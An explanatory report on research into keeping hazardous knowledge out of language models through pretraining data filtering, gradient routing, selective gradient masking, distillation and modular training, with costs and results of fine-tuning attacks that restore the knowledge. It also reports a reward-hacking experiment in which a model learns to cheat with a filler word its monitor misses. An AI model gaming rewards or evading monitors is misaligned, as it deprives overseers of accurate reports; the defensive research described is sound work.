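Data filtering removes hazardous text before pretraining, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of recovering suppressed knowledge. Tamper-resistance training, by contrast, is meant to prevent the recovery of knowledge, such as virology, that the model has already learned. A filtered model resembles the control model in the story experiment by Jain and colleagues, which was never trained on plot twists, except that some unwanted text always gets past the filter.

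Research on filtering is expensive because every test requires training at least one new model from scratch. In the fullest public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models that differed only in which documents were left out of the training data. The computing contract for the pretraining cost $476,000.

### Keywords first, then a classifier

A filter needs examples of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had gathered for the WMDP project. They had a language model pick technical terms out of most of these papers, then dropped terms common across biology. This left 6,178 terms.

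A document with fewer than two terms on the keyword list stays in the training data without further checks. This search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can check whether the remaining documents are really about the hazardous topics. This second stage helps because, in one test, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not targets. Running both stages over all the data took 0.83% as much compute as training one model.

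The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and practice questions. For one filtered model, the researchers deleted every document that the keyword list flagged, about 8.4% in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. For another, they added the classifier in the second phase, which cut the share deleted in that phase to 5%. For a third, they used the classifier in both phases. They repeated some documents for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount of text.

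The table gives percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with classifier in second phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
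| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When the options are hidden, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, without showing them together, and take the most probable as its choice. The filtered models scored about as well as chance (25%) on this test. On the ordinary multiple-choice test, they scored around 35%, even with the easily guessed questions removed. Filtering therefore removed nearly all of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the first test, but at most half of it on the second. General skill at multiple-choice tests may explain the difference, as may knowledge that got through the filter.

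O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored lower because the filter had also deleted practice material, leaving them less used to the multiple-choice format. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The filters did little damage to other capabilities. Filtering by keywords alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the model that had the classifier in its second phase matched the unfiltered model on MMLU and did slightly better on average. But four standard tests could easily miss a loss in a narrow field, and the keyword list removed a good deal of harmless biology.

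### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction, by which they mean a third of the model's lead over guessing:

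$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

The filtered model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose, or on harmless chemistry and biology questions, where an overly broad filter would probably reduce performance first. But the unfiltered model had learned so little about the hazardous topics that filtering could not remove much.

A developer can't tell from a classifier's test score whether a filter will work, and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers tried using the small model first and Sonnet as a second check. When they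 trained a model on data filtered this way, its score on the weapons questions rose slightly, though the filter was meant to lower it. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A two-stage filter worked well enough for O'Brien and colleagues, so the approach is probably sound.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

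### Retraining a filtered model

That test is the main contribution of *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. The attack is demanding because the papers include those from which Li and colleagues drew test questions. The filtered models withstood it better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, and the paper reports a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods.

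"Resistance" here means that the model relearned slowly, not that it learned nothing in 10,000 steps. A later group describes the same result by saying that the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps to recover.

The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to an unrelated job. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. Filtering also has this advantage over refusal training, which harmless fine-tuning can weaken by accident.

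Filtering worked poorly when the prompt supplied the information the model needed. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, and combining it with filtering held up best when each attack was tried separately. But no defence withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. The developer of a hosted model could make use of filtering's weakness by keeping sensitive material in a database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

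O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching the models false biology would work better than filtering alone. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers in two ways, once with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and once so drastically that the text kept returning to school-level cell biology. They mixed these papers into the second phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to relearn under attack, but the false papers often raised their biology scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

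### The price of putting the knowledge back

The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 AI processors. That is 34 processor-hours, or $170 at $5 per processor-hour. Training each model originally took about 15,632 processor-hours on slightly older hardware, some 460 times as many. A single attack may cost less than $170, because O'Brien and colleagues ran four versions and the 17 hours may cover all of them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read the figure that way and put a single run at about $50.

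Either way, the compute required won't stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and point to the cost of data as the obstacle instead, citing the $200,000 or more that Li and colleagues spent on WMDP.

That figure is a poor guide to an attacker's costs. It covers both test questions and text, for chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. A good part of it must have gone to having experts write thousands of questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology text consists of papers from PubMed, a public database of medical and biological research. More generally, anything a filter removes from a collection of public web pages was already public, so someone who wants it can run a similar filter and keep what it catches. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they published their filtering code but held back the text it had removed.

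An experiment in another field shows how little it can cost to restore filtered knowledge when the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Such models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them, for example, to predict what a mutation will do. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The researchers left out the cost of finding the sequences, which they consider reasonable because most of the sequences are in the public domain.

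Averages can also overstate how well this kind of filter works. In the largest model, filtering greatly reduced the accuracy of predictions about mutations in retroviruses but had almost no effect on predictions for the family that includes influenza.

An attacker may not need much data, either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a language model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as a novel, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. It may have improved partly by learning the style of journal articles rather than medical facts. O'Brien and colleagues, who tested factual knowledge, used about 3,000 times as much text.

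The claim that data is the barrier is weak for knowledge in recognisable public papers. It is stronger where the useful facts are scattered and only an expert would know which ones belong together, or where the developer had trained on books and journals that aren't freely available. A novice would also have trouble telling a sound source from a bad one, but as with abliteration, one capable person can retrain a model and upload it for everyone else.

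### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) delete individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to leave biology intact, much as a developer might want to remove knowledge of how to make pathogens but keep ordinary microbiology.

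Their classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. The researchers tried two ways of handling the marked tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads them as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model doesn't see them either. When both methods reduced the model's medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced its biology ability less than document filtering did.

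With removal, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, suffered a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times on medicine, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The slowdown compares a filtered model with unfiltered ones. Let $L_0(C)$ be the error that an unfiltered model makes on medical text after training with compute $C$. If a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ makes the error $L_f$, then

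$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_0},\qquad\text{where } L_0(C_0)=L_f$$

An unfiltered model could have become as good at medical text as the filtered one with a 7,000th of the training compute. That figure probably involves some extrapolation, because a 7,000th of the largest model's compute is less than any model in the series used. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this series, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much as the smallest. Other tests also show a large effect. Filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and an automated judge rated the written answers of models with token filtering about ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model. One answer from a filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

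An attacker can fine-tune directly on medical text and recover the capability far sooner than the 7,000 figure suggests. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning test, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as much, and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times. The document filtering figure is well below the order of magnitude that O'Brien and colleagues report, perhaps because Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured how well the models predicted medical text rather than how well they answered questions.

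Token filtering needs accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers added more errors at random, filtering quickly became less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more tokens. Large enough models still learn most of the harmless material from what remains, although the heaviest filtering made them somewhat worse at everything.

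### Training against the deleted text

Filtering puts the hazardous documents aside and makes no further use of them. Glarou and Jaggi use them to push the model the other way. They delete the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, and pretrain on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step on the most medical quarter of the deleted text, but adjust the weights so as to make the model's predictions worse. In simplified form the step is

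$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_F)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error on the deleted text $\mathcal{D}_F$, $\eta$ is the usual step size and $c$ sets how hard to push. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

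| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER made medicine about 20 times harder to teach than filtering alone did. If the standard for removal is a model that never learned the subject, DETER exceeds it, because its model learns medicine more slowly than one that was never taught it. General ability fell only slightly. Unlike the planted falsehoods in *Deep Ignorance*, DETER gives the model no alternative answer to learn. Glarou and Jaggi found that objectives specifying what the model should predict instead worked less well.

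The protection is still weak in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the model saw in pretraining, and anyone could quickly collect that many tokens of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once and didn't try every kind of attack. One variant they found would have misled a less careful test. In that variant, ordinary training and the steps against medicine shared the running averages that guide each adjustment. The model looked far worse at medicine before the attack, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The variant also did much more harm to the model's performance in biology.

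### Facts and tendencies

Developers have also filtered out toxic and otherwise offensive text, with less success. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used such a filter as part of a plan to build safety into a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. A prompt containing a few bad examples could also make the filtered models misbehave. Some researchers had found that models trained on cleaner text were easier to attack after safety training, and suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

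O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, but not from picking up propensities. A model can learn the common words it needs for an insult, and how people quarrel, from novels, news and comment threads. It learns to follow instructions from almost everything it reads, so deleting the worst pages removes neither ability. But only a few documents may state which mutation changed a particular virus. If the filter catches those, the model has little else to learn that fact from.

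A refusal experiment by Rathi and Radford supports the second half of this. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. If a model had to know medicine to recognise a medical question, the filtered models should have done worse. But the model filtered by token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think the task is easy for such a model because it only has to distinguish words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. Toxic text offers no such clue, since its words are familiar and only their use is objectionable.

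However, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also distinguished poorly between branches of medicine, so a developer couldn't easily teach them to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

The distinction between facts and tendencies is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues drew it after seeing results from studies that used different models and data. A better test would start with one training set, filter out a body of facts for one model and a tendency for another, then attack both models in the same way. It's also unclear where a skill such as writing exploits would fall, since much of it is ordinary programming, which developers want to keep.

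### Larger models

The most encouraging result in this research is that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as they grow. Filtering that worked only in small models would be of little use, because larger models are the ones that might help build a weapon. Rathi and Radford found the trend in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports it in language models of up to 5 billion, and Maiwald and colleagues report it for viral proteins. In the protein models, the gap widened because the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, while a filtered series made only 36% of that gain. The two improved equally on other proteins.

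The studies disagree about whether larger filtered models are also harder to retrain:

| Study | Largest model | Retraining as filtered models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Takes more compute, and a larger share of the pretraining tokens |
| *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* | 5 billion | Gets harder |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Takes a smaller share of the pretraining compute |
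| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering only | 1.03 billion | Takes slightly fewer tokens |

Some of this comes from using different measures. Larger language models usually train on more text, so the number of tokens needed to retrain them can rise while falling as a share of their training data. The protein models all trained on the same amount of data. But the nearly constant token counts for document filtering in *DETER* are hard to reconcile with the idea that size alone will make filtered models safe from tampering. Rathi and Radford also warn that the benefit could eventually reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

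Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the frontier. *Deep Ignorance* used the largest language models with a stated size in these experiments, and it stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, well below the open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. Several leading developers say that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. OpenAI has since reported a weaker effect from filtering in its work on gpt-oss. A good filter could remove more knowledge from a model that would otherwise know far more biology, but such a model may also be better at inferring the missing information.

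## Storing dangerous knowledge in parts that can be deleted

Data filters miss some hazardous pages and delete some harmless science. Even a perfect filter would produce a model of little use to a vetted virologist. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives a model one fixed set of capabilities. A developer has to train two models to get one version that can discuss advanced virology and another that can't, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

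Some researchers instead train the model on all the data but control which weights store the hazardous knowledge, so that they can delete those weights afterwards.

### Gradient routing

For each piece of text, training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. These values make up the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these adjustments depending on what the text is about.

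The developer adds extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model and labels some of the hazardous text. The whole model helps predict every text, but when a text is labelled hazardous, the extra neurons learn from it while the original neurons in the same layers stay unchanged, or training adjusts them slightly in the opposite direction. After training, the developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

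A toy model with two weights shows why this can work even when some labels are missing. The developer will keep the weight $r$ and delete the weight $d$. The model knows a hazardous fact fully when $r+d=1$, and its error on text about that fact is

$$\ell=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r-d)^2$$

The weights $r$ and $d$ both start at 0, and an ordinary training step of size $\eta$ raises each of them by $\eta(1-r-d)$. They rise together and stop at 0.5, so half the knowledge is left after the developer deletes $d$. With gradient routing and perfect labels, only $d$ rises, and it reaches 1, so deleting it removes all the knowledge.

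Suppose the labels miss one hazardous text in five, spread evenly through training. Every hazardous text raises $d$, but only the missed ones raise $r$, so $r$ grows a fifth as fast. The weights stop growing at about $d=0.83$ and $r=0.17$. A filter using the same labels does much worse. It deletes four fifths of the hazardous text, but the model learns the rest through $r$ alone, so with enough training $r$ still reaches 1.

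The missed texts have little effect on $r$ because $d$ already supplies most of the answer, leaving little error to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It works only if the deletable part contributes to predictions on unlabelled text and has learned something useful for them. In the toy model, $d$ would not help to predict a missed text about an unrelated fact, so $r$ would learn that fact.

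A comparison with an older design supports this explanation. In that design, a separate module handles labelled text and is not used to predict anything else. When some labels were missing, deleting the module did not remove the unwanted ability. Cloud and colleagues tested both designs on models with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and tried to remove the ability to write about forests and trees. With incomplete labels, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. With complete labels, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by retraining.

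The researchers also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 virology-related words and word parts, such as "RNA" and "influenza". Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of biology papers. They then did some repair and retrained the model on two biology papers, which is a very weak attack. Its error on biology remained 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. The biology figure was still 0.171 without the 20 routed items, so the method had affected more than those words.

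### Selective GradienT Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less damaging version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). In each block of the network, they reserved a few neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words. They then sorted the training text into three groups:

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
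|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Everything else | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the weights that the developer will delete.

Their main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to predict each kind of text equally well. A higher figure means a greater loss of ability, which is desirable only for biology.

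| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept much of the related science that the strict filter lost. It reduced general knowledge by about as much as training with 5% less compute would (the paper also gives 6%). The filtered models gained general knowledge because they were trained with the same compute on a smaller range of subjects.

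Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered one. This took 92 million tokens of biology for SGTM and for the strict filter, 85 million for the weak filter, and 13 million for RMU, the unlearning method. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so restoring the subject after SGTM or either filter took more than 60% as much biology text as the original training.

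SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may be due to its slightly poorer general ability. The researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early, when its general knowledge matched SGTM's, and the two models took about equally long to recover biology. SGTM's biology knowledge also came back faster at first, so the method had probably suppressed some of it without removing it.

To test the effect of wrong labels, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, and hid some of its labels. In one test, the model read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

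$$\text{leakage}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

Under this definition, a filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, as the absorption explanation predicts.

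This is an easy case, since Spanish looks very different from English and the researchers hid labels at random. A real filter is more likely to miss the same kinds of page repeatedly, such as those with unfamiliar terms. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such systematic errors, but for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. In one toy task, a model could earn extra points by adding any of four filler words, and a monitor recognised only three of them. When the researchers penalised those three, the model learned to use the fourth. Across six such tasks, gradient routing greatly reduced both detected and undetected cheating.

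Some of that success may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. A model that already earns points by cheating in one way has less to gain from discovering another, but a model learning from a fixed collection of text is trained on the missed pages whatever it has already learned. Ward and colleagues also describe their evidence for absorption as weak. Their exploratory tests did not show the clear separation between weights that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

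### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Developers have to plan for gradient routing and SGTM before pretraining. They can apply unlearning to a finished model, but tests by Deeb and Roger suggest that it leaves much of the knowledge in the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose training a new model to imitate the unlearned one. This is distillation, the same general technique that others use to copy hosted models.

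Researchers tested whether training a model to imitate one that never learned an ability is enough to remove that ability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions closely matched those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started with random weights and was trained to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The third model had learned only from the predictions, so it did not inherit the knowledge of Korean that remained in the bilingual model's weights.

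Developers don't have a perfectly filtered model to imitate, or they would use it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and trained a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model was much harder to retrain in Korean than the unlearned one. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model but kept addition and subtraction. The fresh model was less resistant to retraining when the unlearning had worked less well, as with RMU, which had damaged addition and subtraction and left some ability to multiply and divide.

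Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the unlearned model to replace, from none at $\alpha=0$ to all of it at $\alpha=1$. The copy then learns from the unlearned model's predictions until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted subjects or has gone through the pretraining data once.

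More damage makes the unwanted ability harder to restore but takes more compute to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute. For arithmetic, damage helped little until about $\alpha=0.55$. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% as much compute as that retraining, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

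The evidence is weaker for a more realistic model. On Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters, the method slowed relearning on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity tests. But it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Even with a saving of 20–40%, the method is very expensive for a frontier model. It makes more economic sense when a developer already plans to distil a large hosted model into a smaller one, perhaps for open release. The developer could then unlearn the hazardous subject in the large model before distilling it, at little extra cost, and keep the original large model for vetted users.

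### Two versions from one training run

Gradient routing could produce both a complete model and a version without the hazardous weights, with no separate distillation run. The developer would keep the complete model on its own computers for vetted users and publish the other version. It would have to delete the hazardous weights from the published version rather than just disable them, because anyone who downloaded them could switch them back on. The complete model would still contain the dangerous knowledge, so it would remain a target for theft.

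The complete version also has to be good at the restricted subject. The standard form of SGTM failed at this because labelled biology could change so few weights that the model learned the subject badly. Even before deletion, an ordinary model could have matched its biology with 85% less compute. A looser setting let biology change some shared weights and reduced this figure to 30%. After deletion, the figure for the looser setting was 88%, compared with about 95% for a filtered model, so the reduced version kept more biology than the filtered model did.

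*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* offers a better compromise with a method called GRAM, which gives each restricted subject its own module. Text on virology always trains the virology module and sometimes also trains the shared weights, which it did half the time in the main experiment. The researchers used an 800-million-parameter model and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With a module in place, the model predicted text on that subject better than a separate model trained on the same data. With the module deleted, it did nearly as badly as a model never trained on the subject.

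One GRAM training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations, while filtering would need a separate run for each. GRAM also removed more dangerous knowledge than filtering when the researchers hid half the labels. A simpler alternative, which trains a filtered model and then adds a small adapter for each restricted subject, did about as well in the main test. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were active, while the GRAM modules combined well.

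The researchers also tested GRAM on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and it still performed much like filtering. Even with the virology module deleted, larger models knew more virology than smaller ones, so a developer who finds a small model safe after deletion can't assume a larger one is too. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens on each subject, and the researchers expect that more data would restore some of the deleted knowledge.

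Ward and colleagues have used gradient routing on larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. They targeted cheating in these experiments, and trained the 32-billion-parameter model only once with each method. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move hazardous knowledge within a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its many modules for each token. The method trains a chosen set of modules on hazardous text, and trains the others on general text with the chosen set switched off. The shared weights stay frozen, so they would keep any hazardous knowledge they already hold.

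No developer appears to have said that a model it released was trained in any of these ways. The GRAM researchers call their work preliminary, say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models, and have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. AE Studio, which led the research, has publicised a remark by Amodei that modular training may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

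## What removal cannot prevent

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, and a developer published a model that had never learned advanced virology, someone could still give the model a virology paper to read. A capable enough model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn, and a specialist could teach it the rest. For a skill such as hacking, there may be no separate body of knowledge to remove.

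### Documents supplied at the time of use

A language model draws on its weights and on the text in its prompt, which includes the user's question, any attached documents and any pages a search tool has fetched. Removal changes only the weights. The model can still read a virology paper, which mostly takes general language skill and the ordinary biology that developers try to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering made little difference once the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering may also be less effective in protein models that look up related sequences while they work, but they did not test any such models.

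The usual reply is that anyone who can find the right document already has much of the benefit. Let $B$ measure how far someone gets towards a harmful goal. When the documents are available anyway, the model contributes

$$\Delta = B(\text{documents and model}) - B(\text{documents alone})$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, it hardly matters that the filter fails here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice who has the right papers can complete three of ten steps alone, six with a filtered model, and seven with an unfiltered one. The filtered model still adds three steps, and the filter prevents only one.

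The reply is weakest when the user couldn't have found the documents. A novice may not know that a paper exists or which terms to search for, while a model with a search tool can go through hundreds of papers and pick out the few that matter. The reply is also weak when the user can't understand what they find. Specialists write papers for other specialists and leave out what those readers already know, so an explanation can help the user more than the paper itself.

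Troubleshooting is harder to judge. When an experiment fails, no paper describes that particular failure, so someone has to work out the cause from the details. A filtered model may do this badly because the documents lack the necessary background, or it may do it well because much laboratory troubleshooting is the same for harmless and dangerous organisms. The test by O'Brien and colleagues can't settle this, since each question came from the abstract in the prompt and the models mainly had to read. A better test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same papers and ask them to diagnose the same failed, harmless experiments.

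The developer of a hosted model can screen what the model's search tool returns and check its answers, but someone running an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool or document collection.

### Working out the missing facts

Filters remove text that states a hazardous fact, but not everything from which someone could infer it. General chemistry and molecular biology stay in the training data, along with news stories, histories and papers in related fields that mention the subject. A model that reasons well might combine these to infer the fact. A user could also describe the effect they want without naming the subject, so that the model treats the request as an ordinary science problem. A developer could prevent this only by removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for most other purposes.

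*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can make such inferences. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No training example identified the city. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without any examples in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. The models succeeded on a range of similar tasks but were unreliable, especially when a smaller model had to learn a complex structure.

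*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports a less worrying result. It tested whether models could infer a new fact by combining separate facts from their training. They were poor at this, even when the related facts had appeared next to each other in the training text. They did the same reasoning easily when the facts were in the prompt.

The models' poor results in these two 2024 experiments are weak evidence about current models, because newer models usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This lets them recall facts one at a time and then combine them as if the facts had been in the prompt.

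A better reason for doubting the reconstruction argument is that many hazardous facts can't be deduced. The distances in the Paris experiment are enough to work out the answer, but general biology isn't enough to work out which mutation will make a particular virus spread more easily. Scientists learn such things by experiment. Without the results, a brilliant reasoner could list candidates but would have to test them. Reasoning should go further where well-understood principles determine the answer, as in much of chemistry and engineering. It could also help with planning, where a sensible guess is often good enough.

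Some more direct evidence comes from protein models. Maiwald and colleagues took a model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which its filter had allowed. The model then got better at ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Its rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, rose from 0.141 to 0.214. Fine-tuning closed 63% of the original gap between this model and an unfiltered one. On a separate set of viruses with no close relatives in the fine-tuning data, it closed 33% of the gap.

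Fine-tuning on harmless data restored part of what the filter had removed. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead, so both models may mainly have become better at the task in general. Other results from the study suggest that specific knowledge doesn't spread far. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, the model became worse at predicting those families and hardly changed on the others. The loss would have been smaller if the model could have inferred one family from another.

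None of this shows what a frontier language model could reconstruct. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. A developer also has to revisit this question as models improve, because a filter that was sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for a successor that reasons better from the same text.

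### Hacking and ordinary programming

Biology suits filtering because relatively few documents state the most hazardous facts. Hacking is different. To find a vulnerability in a program, someone reads the code and notices where it could do something its author didn't intend. Programmers do the same when they look for bugs, and they have to find a vulnerability before they can fix it. A developer could delete published exploits and hacking tutorials from the training data, but a model that has learned to program well would keep most of the underlying skill. (The same overlap makes it hard to keep hacking ability from a model that might use it on its own initiative.)

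Casper and colleagues consider filtering unproven for harmful capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking, which overlaps with defensive security. The GRAM experiments included a removable cybersecurity module, but they measured how well small models predicted text about cybersecurity. A model that predicts such text poorly can still be good at finding bugs in programs.

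A model can become better at cyber tasks without being trained specifically for them. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, was better at these tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific cyber training, and attributes any cyber skill it has to general improvements. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities at close to the rate of Mythos 5 but is considerably worse at developing exploits, and Anthropic says it deliberately avoided training the model on offensive tasks.

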